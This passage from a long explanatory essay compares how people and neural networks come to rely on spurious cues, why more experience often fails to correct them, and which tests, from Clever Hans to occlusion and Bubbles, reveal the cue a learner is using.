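As expected, the smaller model became stuck on the shortcut. The larger one also learned the shortcut first, but often went on to learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut gives the right answer for 90% of the lists, those lists produce almost no error, so nearly all the remaining training signal comes from the exceptions. By the end of training, the signal from the exceptions was about 17 times as strong as the signal from the other lists in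 the larger model, and about 9 times as strong in the smaller one. The smaller model did not learn from this signal, so a strong signal from the exceptions was evidently not enough.

A shortcut that is right 50% of the time carries no information, so the larger model's 0% also shows how hard the true rule was to learn without a useful shortcut. In a version of the task with three possible answers, a shortcut that was right much less often than chance (one in three) helped as much as one that was right much more often. The benefit seems to come from having any partial pattern to start with.

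These results don't yet support strong conclusions. A run counted as a success if it answered every test list correctly at any recorded point. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the larger model succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut. The smaller model did better than the larger one on one of the four tasks. Chou and Hoang observed the changing signals without altering them, so saturation may not have caused the success.

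Still, the finding shows that the usual picture of starvation is too simple. An easy cue removes the error on the cases it gets right and leaves the error on the rest. The outcome then depends on whether the network memorises these exceptions or finds a rule that covers them. The Waterbirds network had only 56 images of waterbirds on land, few enough to memorise. These transformers had about 1,600 exceptions at the 90% setting, which may have made a general rule easier to learn than the individual exceptions.

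### What makes people neglect a cue?

People select what to process, whereas an ordinary network processes every input on every example, even if some inputs end up with little influence. *Models of attentional learning* (Kruschke, 2011) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort objects that varied in two properties. They learned much faster when one property was enough than when they had to combine both, even though the categories were slightly better separated in the harder version. Ignoring a property evidently makes the task easier for people.

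Selective attention also offers another explanation of blocking, which is that people may learn to ignore the second cue. The Rescorla-Wagner rule implies instead that they learn little or nothing about it, so they should learn about it at the normal speed if it later becomes useful. In Kruschke and Blair's *Blocking and backward blocking involve learned inattention*, people were slower to learn about a cue after it had been blocked. *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?* likewise describes evidence that blocking turns people's attention away from the blocked cue.

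People also neglect cues because their working memory is limited. This limit kept them from learning the coloured bars in the invented figures even when no other cue was present, so it differs from blocking.

People also prefer simple rules, though what is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. In a 1961 experiment, which Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) discuss in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, people learned to divide objects with three yes-or-no properties into two groups. The easiest rule used one property. The next easiest required two particular properties to match, so that an object belonged if, for instance, it was both large and black or neither. A majority rule, under which an object belonged if it had at least two of the three properties, was harder.

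A linear network has the opposite difficulty. It can learn the majority rule by adding up the properties, but not the matching rule, because each property counts for membership in some cases and against it in others. Networks with more layers can learn both, but Hermann and colleagues cite work in which such networks still favoured cues with a linear relationship to the answer. People seem to favour rules that mention fewer properties or have shorter descriptions.

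Marinescu and colleagues built this human preference into a network by first training it on 10,000 categories, most of them defined by short logical rules. They then gave it nine examples of a new category and compared its answers about 16 objects with people's. Its answers explained 95% of the variation in people's answers. Without the first round of training, the same kind of network explained none of the variation, because it gave every object the same 52% chance of belonging to the category. That network learned so little from the nine examples that the comparison does not show which rule it would have learned after more training.

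The last human cause may not involve competition during learning. Kahneman has argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. The students who judged links between handwriting and personality may have done this when they relied on the meanings of the words.

### How much is the same mechanism?

Overshadowing in a linear network and gradient starvation in a deep one work by nearly the same mechanism. In both, training reduces an error shared by all the cues, so if the network learns one cue faster, little error is left for learning the others. Nonlinear layers further bias a network towards available cues, so the equation for linear networks does not predict how large the effect will be in a deep network.

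The match between networks and living learners is less certain, even though the same equation describes both. Blocking may not always have the same cause. Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002), in *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, concluded that their rabbits had not learned to ignore the blocked cue, and took this as indirect support for learning from error. The human evidence points at least partly to attention. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), in *Selectivity in associative learning*, argue that cue competition in people can arise when they take in the information, retain it or respond, so a person might know about the second cue and still not use it.

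Blocking can also be hard to produce. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports that Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments. In reply, Fabian Soto argued that many of those experiments used cues of the same type, such as two lights, for which newer theories predict weak blocking or none. If he is right, the original rule does not fully describe how animals combine similar cues.

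Two systems can also follow equivalent equations and still behave differently. In *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, Dawson shows that a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, can make different predictions from the formally equivalent Rescorla-Wagner rule because the two use different step-by-step procedures. Equivalent equations are a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but finding one takes experiments that test those procedures.

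People and networks both stop at easy rules, but they find different rules easy, so their preferences for simplicity are only loosely alike. Human selective attention and limited working memory have no close counterpart in an ordinary image classifier. Transformers have a component called attention, but it is a set of weightings that the network learns from the same error as everything else, and it does not force the network to leave most of the input unprocessed.

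These differences affect what happens when a favoured cue starts to fail. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the failure creates new error and the neglected cue begins to gain strength at once, but a person who has learned to ignore that cue has to start noticing it before they can learn from it.

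## Why does more experience often fail to correct a spurious cue, and what kind of experience does?

Learners give more weight to a neglected cue only when they see the favoured one produce errors, and often they never see those errors. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, argue that people usually don't question the conditions in which they learned something, and that acting on a false belief can then reinforce it.

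### Predictions that come true by themselves

Early in the 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever in its first stages. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts. His forecasts kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them. The medical author Lewis Thomas told the story, and Hogarth and colleagues repeat it.

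His feedback was accurate, since the patients really did have typhoid. Each new patient gave him another correct forecast, so a longer career would only have made him more confident. To find his mistake, he needed to make forecasts about patients he hadn't touched. The story is an anecdote, and nobody counted the cases. The mentored recruits in the first section are a milder example, since the company's treatment of high scorers helped produce the success that the test seemed to predict.

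### The applicants nobody hired

Einhorn and Hogarth asked in 1978 why people stay confident in judgments that predict poorly. Part of their answer was that people who select cases usually learn only how the ones they accept turn out.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job. The manager hires the 50 who have a firm handshake, and 40 of them do well. The other 50 would have done well at the same rate.

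| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm handshake (hired) | 40 | 10 |
| Weak handshake (rejected) | 40 | 10 |

The manager sees only the top row, a success rate of 80%. Judging applicants by their handshake gives the right answer for the 40 hired people who do well and the 10 rejected people who would have done badly, which is 50 out of 100, the same as tossing a coin. Ten more years of hiring would add 500 people to the top row and none to the bottom one. The manager's records would look the same even if 95% of the rejected applicants would have done well, in which case a firm handshake would be a bad sign.

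The high success rate also removes any reason to try something else. *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* reports three experiments in which early evidence made one option look more rewarding than it really was, compared with the alternative. When people then chose freely, the bias lasted if most outcomes were good but not if most were bad. A manager whose hires mostly failed would presumably start looking at other applicants.

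Hiring ten randomly chosen applicants with weak handshakes would provide the missing evidence. About eight should do well. If the handshake were a good cue and only half of the rejected applicants could do the job, eight or more would succeed only about one time in 18.

Something close to this happened by accident in 1979, when a change in the law made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely on the basis of interviews in which each interviewer asked whatever they liked. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that after medical school and one further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from those accepted at first in drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. Fifty people are too few to rule out a small difference,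 but without the new law the school would have had no evidence of how they would perform.

### Hot stoves and dangerous bees

Someone who hears one dull lecture in a series that is usually good may never go back, and so never learn that the series is good. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot-stove effect in 2001. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because someone who hears the one good lecture in a dull series will go back and hear the dull ones.

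The lecture-goer got stuck through bad luck, but Rich and Gureckis (2015) showed in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that people can get stuck in the same way when luck plays no part. They asked 101 people to play beekeepers. The 16 kinds of cartoon bee differed in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. A kind was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as spots and double wings. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

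A player who notices spots but not wings will think that half of all spotted bees sting. Since a sting loses the player five times what honey gains, the sensible choice is to avoid every spotted bee. The player never gets stung again, but also never discovers that spotted bees with single wings are friendly.

Half of the players learned what a hive contained only if they harvested from it, while the other half found out even when they avoided it. After 64 rounds, everyone took a test without feedback. Players who had always received feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the others. The choices of players with restricted feedback also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, and following such a rule perfectly gives 75%. The true share of dangerous hives was 25%. Players with restricted feedback estimated it at 35.8% and the other group at 28.2%, though the difference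 between the groups was only marginally significant.

Restricted feedback also means less feedback, which could have explained the result. Rich and Gureckis therefore simulated a learner that could shift its attention between features. It fell into the trap when it had to approach a bee to learn about it, but not when it received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. A version that could not shift its attention also avoided the trap, although it learned more slowly. In the simulation, the trap required both selective attention and feedback that depended on the learner's own choices.

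Rich and Gureckis (2018) then ran a larger set of experiments in *The limits of learning* and found that people still fell into the trap after several changes to the task that should have prevented it. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* that about 45% of participants settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% learned the correct one. FORRT's record for *The limits of learning*, part of an atlas of repeated studies, lists two successful replications, one of which found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

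In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version with eight kinds of bee and controlled which bees people met first. In the narrow order, a single feature at first seemed to separate friendly from dangerous bees. In the varied order, people met every friendly combination of the two relevant features before the first dangerous bee.

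| Feedback | First 24 bees | Learned the two-feature rule | Used a one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | Random order | 72% | 5.3% |
| Every time | Narrow order | 72% | 8% |
| Every time | Varied order | 83.8% | 3.7% |
| Only after approaching | Random order | 48% | 21.3% |
| Only after approaching | Narrow order | 40% | 42.7% |
| Only after approaching | Varied order | 54% | 28.9% |

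*Results of the final test, with 75 to 80 people in each row. The remaining people followed neither rule consistently.*

More practice did not help people who were already trapped. In one of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, 19 such players played another 64 rounds alone, and none learned the correct rule.

Spotted bees were dangerous more often than striped ones, so the feature these players relied on was not strictly spurious. Their mistake was to treat spots alone as proof of danger. But players would keep relying on a worthless cue in the same way, because a player who avoids every spotted bee gets no evidence about any of them.

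### More data from the same source

In ordinary training, a network receives the answer to every example, whatever it guesses, like the players who always received feedback. It cannot miss feedback by avoiding examples, so its shortcuts survive more data for other reasons.

One reason more experience can fail to correct a spurious cue is that the cue may be the best predictor in the data, as in the first section's worked example. With a small sample, a network might by chance rely on the cue a little more or less than it would with the best weights for the learning setting. A larger sample brings the network closer to those weights, and so makes its reliance on the cue more certain.

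More experience may also fail to correct a spurious cue because the data don't distinguish between the cues. The pictures of stars and moons fitted a rule about shape and a rule about location equally well, and so would a million more with the same layout.

More data from the same source can help if it contains exceptions to the spurious cue and the core cue explains them. Ten times as many Waterbirds photographs, in the same proportions, would include 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, which would be harder for a network to memorise. But a network may not learn the rule behind the exceptions even when there are many, and the small transformers kept using their shortcut.

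### Equal scores, different behaviour

When several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one is learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on an in-distribution test. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

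The previous section's two-cue network is a small example. It had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and it got every case wrong when its first cue reversed. From a different starting point, it could have ended up with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Both versions would give the same results on any in-distribution test, but the second would get every case right after the reversal.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and making predictions from health records. They trained several copies of each network, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Then they gave the copies stress tests. Some compared accuracy between groups of cases, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and some checked whether a small edit to an input changed the answer when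 it should not. In every application, copies with nearly the same score on ordinary tests differed on the stress tests.

The spread between copies helps separate two kinds of failure. Networks that learn to diagnose skin cancer from a doctor's ink marks are likely to fail together. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule for the training data has to use them. When the copies differ, some have learned a better rule that is equally accurate on ordinary data, and an arbitrary choice in training determined which ones learned it. Engineers can then train several networks and keep the one that does best on the stress test, provided they have thought of the right test.

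Experts with equal records may rely on different cues. When colour and shape were equally good cues in the invented figures, about half of the participants relied on each, but their average scores did not show this split.

### When a network does choose its cases

In ordinary training, a network differs from the hiring manager because someone else chose its examples and labelled them all. Once a network is in use, however, its decisions can limit which outcomes are recorded, as the manager's do. If a company screens applicants with a network and later trains a new one on its staff records, those records contain no outcomes for anyone the old network rejected. A system that helps decide which moles need a biopsy would leave a similar gap, since nobody examines tissue from the moles it rules out.

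Programs that learn by trial and error can have the problem from the start, because their actions determine what feedback they get. The simulated beekeeper, a program of this kind, got stuck when its feedback depended on its choices and learned the rule when the feedback did not depend on them.

### Why bad cues feel reliable

In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. The training school's results later showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. As Kahneman and Klein recount, this did not weaken his conviction about the next candidate. He called this experience the illusion of validity. He did receive feedback, but it was a statistic about many candidates, and it had little effect on his impression of any one of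 them.

Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of evidence fit together, whatever their quality. Agreement between independent pieces is a good sign. If two independent signs are each right 70% of the time and the two possible answers are equally common, an answer they agree on is about 84% likely to be right. If the second sign just repeats the first, the answer is still only 70% likely to be right, though the agreement may feel just as convincing. This is why Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy, redundant evidence produces too much confidence.

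Dana and colleagues found that interviewers can feel they have learned a lot about a person even when that person stops answering honestly partway through. They had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for a term. In one version, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break the interviewee secretly chose answers according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. These interviewers agreed that they could infer a lot about the person as strongly as those who got honest answers, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 4 compared with 2.72.

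Interviews also made the predictions worse. Across all versions, the students' predictions correlated at 0.31 with the real grades when they had interviewed the person, and at 0.61 when they had only background information. Predictions based only on the interviewee's earlier grades, which the students also had, would have correlated at 0.65.

Experience in a wicked environment can add to this false confidence. When feedback is missing or misleading, people can learn to be confident in quite inaccurate responses (Hogarth, 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*).

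A network's confidence can mislead in a similar way. A network that combines the two cues in the worked example as well as the learning setting allows should give its answer a probability of 99% when the cues agree. When they disagree, it should give the spurious cue's answer a probability of 77%. The cues disagree more often in the target setting, so the network's average confidence falls there, but not nearly enough.

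| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning setting | 95% | 95% |
| Target setting | 88% | 50% |

Real networks have shown the same weakness. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating a network's uncertainty and found that every method's estimates became less reliable as the data differed more from the training data. The confidence of the COVID-19 network in the section on medicine that a healthy patient was ill rose sharply when its creators swapped a marker at the edge of the X-ray.

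More recently, chatbots have confidently described images that nobody had attached. But a missing image is an extreme case, so this is only weak evidence about whether a model's confidence would fall by the right amount in other cases, such as X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital.

### Experience that helps people

Seeing the results of rejected options made the biggest difference in the bee task. When Liu and colleagues' participants got feedback every time, whether or not they chose the bee, at least 72% learned the correct rule, whatever order the bees came in. An employer can sometimes get similar feedback by finding out how rejected applicants did in similar jobs elsewhere.

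Early variety may also help. When feedback came only after approaching, 28.9% of people used a one-feature rule after the varied order, compared with 42.7% after the narrow order. But the figure was 21.3% after a random order, so arranged variety did no better than chance variety. These results are firmer evidence that a narrow start does harm than that early variety helps.

Curiosity also provides variety. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that young children explored more than adults in a similar task and learned more about how it really worked, although exploring can lead to greater losses in the short run.

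Learners risk less by watching someone else. In Budiono and colleagues' second experiment, 25 trapped players could see the choices, but not the winnings, of a partner (a computer program) that followed the correct rule, and a third of them learned it. When the partner was stuck on a different one-feature rule, over 90% of players stayed trapped, even though this partner kept approaching the bees they were wrongly avoiding. The players may have found the partner's rule hard to work out, or may have decided that the partner was incompetent.

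When real feedback is slow or biased, a simulation can replace it. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people faced probability problems that most people get wrong. They judged quite accurately after watching a simulated process produce one outcome after another instead of calculating. The method suits problems whose structure someone already knows. If back burns always climbed the slope in a simulated fire, firefighters would learn the same shortcut from it as from real fires.

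### Making rare cases count

Engineers can change what a network learns from existing examples. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group's influence depends on its size. In the Waterbirds dataset, the few waterbirds shown on land therefore have very little influence.

Group reweighting starts by labelling each image with its group, such as "waterbird on land". Each image is then weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that all four groups have equal influence. A waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. A rule that looks only at the background gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so weighting lowers its accuracy from 95% to 50%, and training no longer rewards the network for following it.

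Sagawa and colleagues, who made Waterbirds, used a version called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. After each training step, it raises the weight of the groups on which the network is doing worst, so that those groups count for more in the next step.

Either version loses its effect if the network memorises the rare images, because once the error on all 56 is close to zero, multiplying it by 62 changes little. With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. Combining group DRO with early stopping, which ended training before the network could memorise the rare images, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%.

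A method that needs less computation is to train the network in the usual way and then retrain only its final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work if the network has already learned to detect the core cue but gives it too little weight.

### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with Colored MNIST, doesn't require labels for the spurious cue, but it does require data from at least two environments, such as two hospitals, where the cue differs in how well it predicts the outcome.

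The method treats a network as two parts, one that extracts cues from the input and a classifier that turns them into an answer. It requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in every environment. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour alone should assign 80% probability to its answers in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, so no single colour classifier can be the best in both. Shape was right 75% of the time in both parts, so a single classifier based on shape fits both equally well.

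Checking every possible classifier would take too long, so in practice the network minimises a sum over the environments:

Σ [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope measures how fast the error in one environment would change if the classifier became slightly more or less confident overall. If the slope is zero in every environment, no such adjustment would reduce the error in any of them. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises nonzero slopes.

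A network trained this way scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% when the colours were reversed. The ordinarily trained network scored only 17.1% on the reversed colours. But the method depends on how often colour matches the label differing between the environments. If colour had matched the label 80% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as shape, and more accurate.

### How the methods compare with ordinary training

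Results like these come from the methods' inventors. Fairer comparisons, which give every method the same data and the same amount of tuning, have been less encouraging. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites several in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods. In the best known, from 2021, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that no alternative they tested, including group DRO and invariant risk minimization, beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. But most of their datasets varied the style or source of the pictures and did not contain a known spurious cue, so the methods may still remove such cues in some cases.

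Delzer and Bender compared methods under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious cue. The cue was just as strong in the validation set, the examples used to choose a method's settings. This is realistic, but it leaves very few exceptions to the cue in that set. With only five such images, getting one more right raises the measured accuracy on exceptions by 20 points, so chance can easily pick the wrong settings. Earlier studies had often used validation sets with many exceptions.

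They tested group DRO, retraining of the final layer, and three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It makes small changes to a picture that alter the network's answer, then adds the changed pictures to the training data to break the link with the spurious cue. Sidney Bender had helped invent this method, so an independent test would be welcome. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas engineers usually apply it from the start.

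Most of the methods also required a label for each image's group. Labeling the images by hand is often impractical. An automatic tool that sorts images by how the network seems to have judged them had trouble with complicated cues and very small groups.

The 2025 work on generative classifiers and the 2026 robot experiments, both described earlier, also suggest that changing the training method can reduce reliance on shortcuts.

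### What the benefit of variety implies

Varied experience helps people and networks only if it includes cases where the cue and the outcome don't go together. Pooling X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia gave a network a new spurious cue, the hospital. A manager who moves to a second company that also hires people for their firm handshakes gets more varied experience but still learns nothing about people with weak handshakes.

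Separating the two cues helps both kinds of learner, which suggests that their failures share a cause in the cases they learn from. This is weak evidence that they learn in the same way, because it would help almost any learner, even a program that counts how often each cue is right. The way the remedy fails is more informative, because it differs between the two. Most of the trapped beekeepers never changed their rule, even though they could watch a partner approach the bees they were avoiding. The Waterbirds network did learn from its exceptions, but it could memorise them and still rely on the background for new birds.

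## Which tests show what cue a learner is using?

To find out which cue a learner uses, researchers change the cases, or the setting they come from, and see whether the answers change. An early example involved Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed able to read, spell and do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof.

### Clever Hans

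In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested the horse in 1904. He held up numbered cards so that nobody present could see the number, and asked Hans to tap it out. Hans was right in 8% of 49 trials, but in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial, so the difference could not be due to the horse being tired or unsettled. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the answers.

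Hans evidently needed a cue from someone who knew the answer. Pfungst tested whether the cue was visual by fitting Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand beside him, within earshot. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so they did not cause the errors just by bothering him.

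Smaller blinders had given a less clear result. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered 72% of these correctly. In the 25 trials when he definitely could not see, he answered 24% correctly. Anyone who counted all 64 of these trials as "unseen" would have found him right about half the time and might have concluded that he didn't need to see. A Berlin newspaper did report that he could still answer with blinders on.

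These controls showed that the cue was visual, but not what it was. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, which made Hans start tapping. When the taps reached the right number, he jerked his head up very slightly, which made Hans stop. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst then learned to make Hans succeed or fail by making or suppressing them deliberately.

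### Hiding part of the scene

Sports scientists use a similar method, called occlusion, to study how athletes anticipate an opponent's action. *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions* (Jalali, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early study of tennis serves in which the video stopped 0.042 seconds before the racquet met the ball. Experts still predicted where the serve would land better than chance, so they must have used something that came before the ball's flight. Jackson and Mogan later hid parts of the picture. Experts stayed above chance when the server's lower body was hidden, but not when the ball toss was hidden. Hiding the arm and racquet reduced their accuracy less than hiding the toss did.

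If a tennis player's accuracy falls when part of the scene is hidden, the player was probably using something there. The player may still prefer a cue in the hidden part, without depending on it, even if accuracy does not fall. Occlusion studies, which hide parts of the scene in this way, pointed to the racquet and arm as the important cues, but *The role of proximal body information on anticipatory judgment in tennis* cites work with a different method suggesting that skilled players also use the hips, shoulders and legs.

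Researchers can also do the reverse and show only the suspected cue. Causer, Smeeton and Williams (2017), in *Expertise differences in anticipatory judgements during a temporally and spatially occluded task*, showed football goalkeepers videos of penalty kicks that stopped before the foot met the ball. In some, only the kicker's hips were visible. From the hips alone, skilled goalkeepers predicted the kick better than chance even when the video stopped 0.16 seconds before contact, while less skilled ones could not do so that early. The hips therefore provide some usable information, although both groups did better when they saw the whole body. The result does not show how much a goalkeeper relies on the hips when everything else is visible.

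Researchers can cover each part of an image in turn with a grey patch and record where the patch lowers a network's accuracy. *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* used this method on a network that recognises emotions in faces, to compare the parts the network used with those people use. Instead of covering regions, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes an automatic test that removes one band of visual detail at a time, from coarse to fine, and ranks the bands by how much the network's error grows. The test then measures how well the network does with only the top 5% of bands.

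The network has probably never seen a grey patch, so accuracy may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the patch hides a cue the network uses. Covering an unimportant area of the same size helps to separate these explanations. Pfungst similarly kept blinders on Hans both when the horse could see the questioner and when he couldn't.

### Revealing random parts

With occlusion, the researcher has to choose what to hide. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a method that instead covers the picture except for small, soft-edged windows, placed at random on each trial. Over many trials, right answers tend to be more common when the windows show useful parts of the picture.

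In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) taught 45 students to recognise ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then named the person, another judged whether the face was male or female, and a third judged whether it had an expression. A program adjusted the number of windows so that the students answered correctly about 75% of the time.

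For each spot, the researchers calculated the percentage of correct answers in trials where it was visible. A spot that makes no difference scores about 75%. If one eye is visible in 200 trials and the student is right in 180, that spot scores 90%, so seeing the eye helped. At the finest level of detail, students used the eyes, mouth and chin to name a person, the eye on the left of the picture to judge sex, and the mouth to judge expression. The faces were the same in all three tasks, so the differences came from what the students were trying to do.

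Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour (2017), in *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, ran Bubbles on 22 people and on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Both had to tell two model cars apart in 13 views that varied in position, size and rotation. Each person tended to use the same parts of a car across views, though the parts differed from person to person. AlexNet used different parts in different views. When the two cars looked more alike, the parts people used also began to depend on the view. AlexNet is obsolete, so the result may not hold for current networks. The method is still in use. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* applied it to classifiers built on a later network, VGG-16, to compare them with rats that had taken the same kind of test.

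The main objection to Bubbles is that seeing only fragments of a picture may change how people do the task. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, point out that someone who normally uses one of several good cues has to use whichever one a window reveals, so the resulting map could mark all of them as important. They tested the method on a task in which people judged whether four notched discs outlined a fat or a thin square. Earlier work had used the whole pattern with random visual noise added, and found that when the discs produced an illusory square, people used one or two of its whole sides, including the gaps where the edge was illusory. Murray and Gold found that Bubbles drastically changed people's strategies, and they generally recommend adding noise to the whole picture instead.

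Jalali and colleagues found another problem when they used Bubbles on tennis videos with windows that varied in both place and time. One area appeared useful as early as 0.6 seconds before the racquet met the ball, although in the videos of ground strokes the player had not yet reached it. The researchers think an early window sometimes drew people's attention to a place where a later window revealed something useful.

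### Changing one cue

A matched-case test leaves everything visible and changes one thing. Researchers who study hiring, for example, send employers résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name. The bushfire experiment likewise changed only the description of the fire. *Influence of conflicting prior information on action anticipation in soccer players* reports a related experiment in which goalkeepers and non-athletes predicted penalty kicks with or without advance information about the direction. The information improved their accuracy, especially when the video stopped 0.05 or 0.1 seconds before the kick. People evidently used it more when they had seen less of the kicker's movement.

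Tests of networks can use much finer edits. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes a test for programs that classify music, which slightly adjusts the balance of high and low tones in a recording. This should not change what kind of music it is, so a network whose answer changes was using something other than the music. Another study tested programs that detect fake voices by adding or removing sounds unrelated to whether a voice was genuine.

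If an edit changes only one cue and the learner's answer changes, that proves the cue influences the learner, but not that the cue is spurious. Changing only one cue is harder, because a name on a résumé can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, and editing software can leave its own traces in a picture.

If removing a cue doesn't change the answer, the learner may be relying on a correlated cue that the edit left in place. Suppose a network has learned to associate both rulers and ink marks with skin cancer. If someone erases the ruler from a photograph but leaves the ink, the network may still answer "cancer", and the tester may wrongly conclude that it ignores doctors' marks. Erasing each one separately, and then both together, would reveal the mistake. The cue-conflict and suppression tests of shape and texture have the same weakness if they leave a third cue, such as colour, in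 place.

### Moving the learner to another setting

Testing a learner in a new setting can expose a cue that no longer works there. Andrew and Causer (2022), in *Does anticipation of penalty kicks in soccer transfer*, asked 216 athletes from different sports to predict penalty kicks in football. Skilled footballers were more accurate than skilled athletes from sports such as rugby or swimming, who were about as accurate as less skilled footballers. This suggests that the skill depends on experience with football. But the athletes from other sports may have done worse because they relied on a cue from their own sport or because they had no useful cue, and the accuracy scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

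*Accuracy of Outcome Anticipation, But Not Gaze Behavior, Differs* makes a closer comparison by staying within one sport. People predicted the outcomes of handball penalties by left-handed and right-handed throwers. Their accuracy differed between the two, although they looked in similar places. Knowing where someone looks may therefore not explain why a change of setting affects their accuracy.

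With networks, researchers can precisely control how a cue changes between training and testing. *SpurBreast* (2025) used breast scans to create training sets in which one cue matched the label. When that cue was the strength of the scanner's magnet or the vertical alignment of the image, networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation scans with the same link and about 50% on test scans without it. When the cue was the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. Networks trained without any such link performed consistently across the sets of scans, which shows that the test scans were not simply harder.

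Researchers can also increase the mismatch step by step. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested programs that learn to recognise a new kind of sound from one or five examples. Accuracy fell when the background sounds no longer matched those in the examples, and fell further when the backgrounds more often matched examples of the wrong class.

Without such controls, a drop in accuracy could have causes other than reliance on a spurious cue. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that a major source of the drop was a larger share of confusing pictures in the new sets of images. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on a spurious cue either, since the new setting may contain the same cue, as with the question-answering datasets in the first section.

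| Test | Example with people | Example with networks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide part of the scene | Show a tennis serve without the ball toss | Cover part of a face with a grey patch | The learner may switch to another cue, or the altered picture may be confusing |
| Reveal random parts | Show a face through random windows | Show a car through random windows | Seeing fragments can change how the learner does the task |
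| Change one cue | Describe the same fire as a back burn | Slightly adjust the tone of a recording | The edit may change a second cue or leave a correlated one |
| Move to another setting | Ask rugby players to predict football penalties | Break the link between scanner and diagnosis | The new cases may be harder, or may contain the same spurious cue |

### Why networks are easier to retest

If nobody changes a network's weights, earlier trials leave no trace in it. Researchers can show it the same X-ray a thousand times, each with a different edit. (With a chatbot, each trial needs a new conversation, and it may take several tries to see how much the answers vary by chance.)

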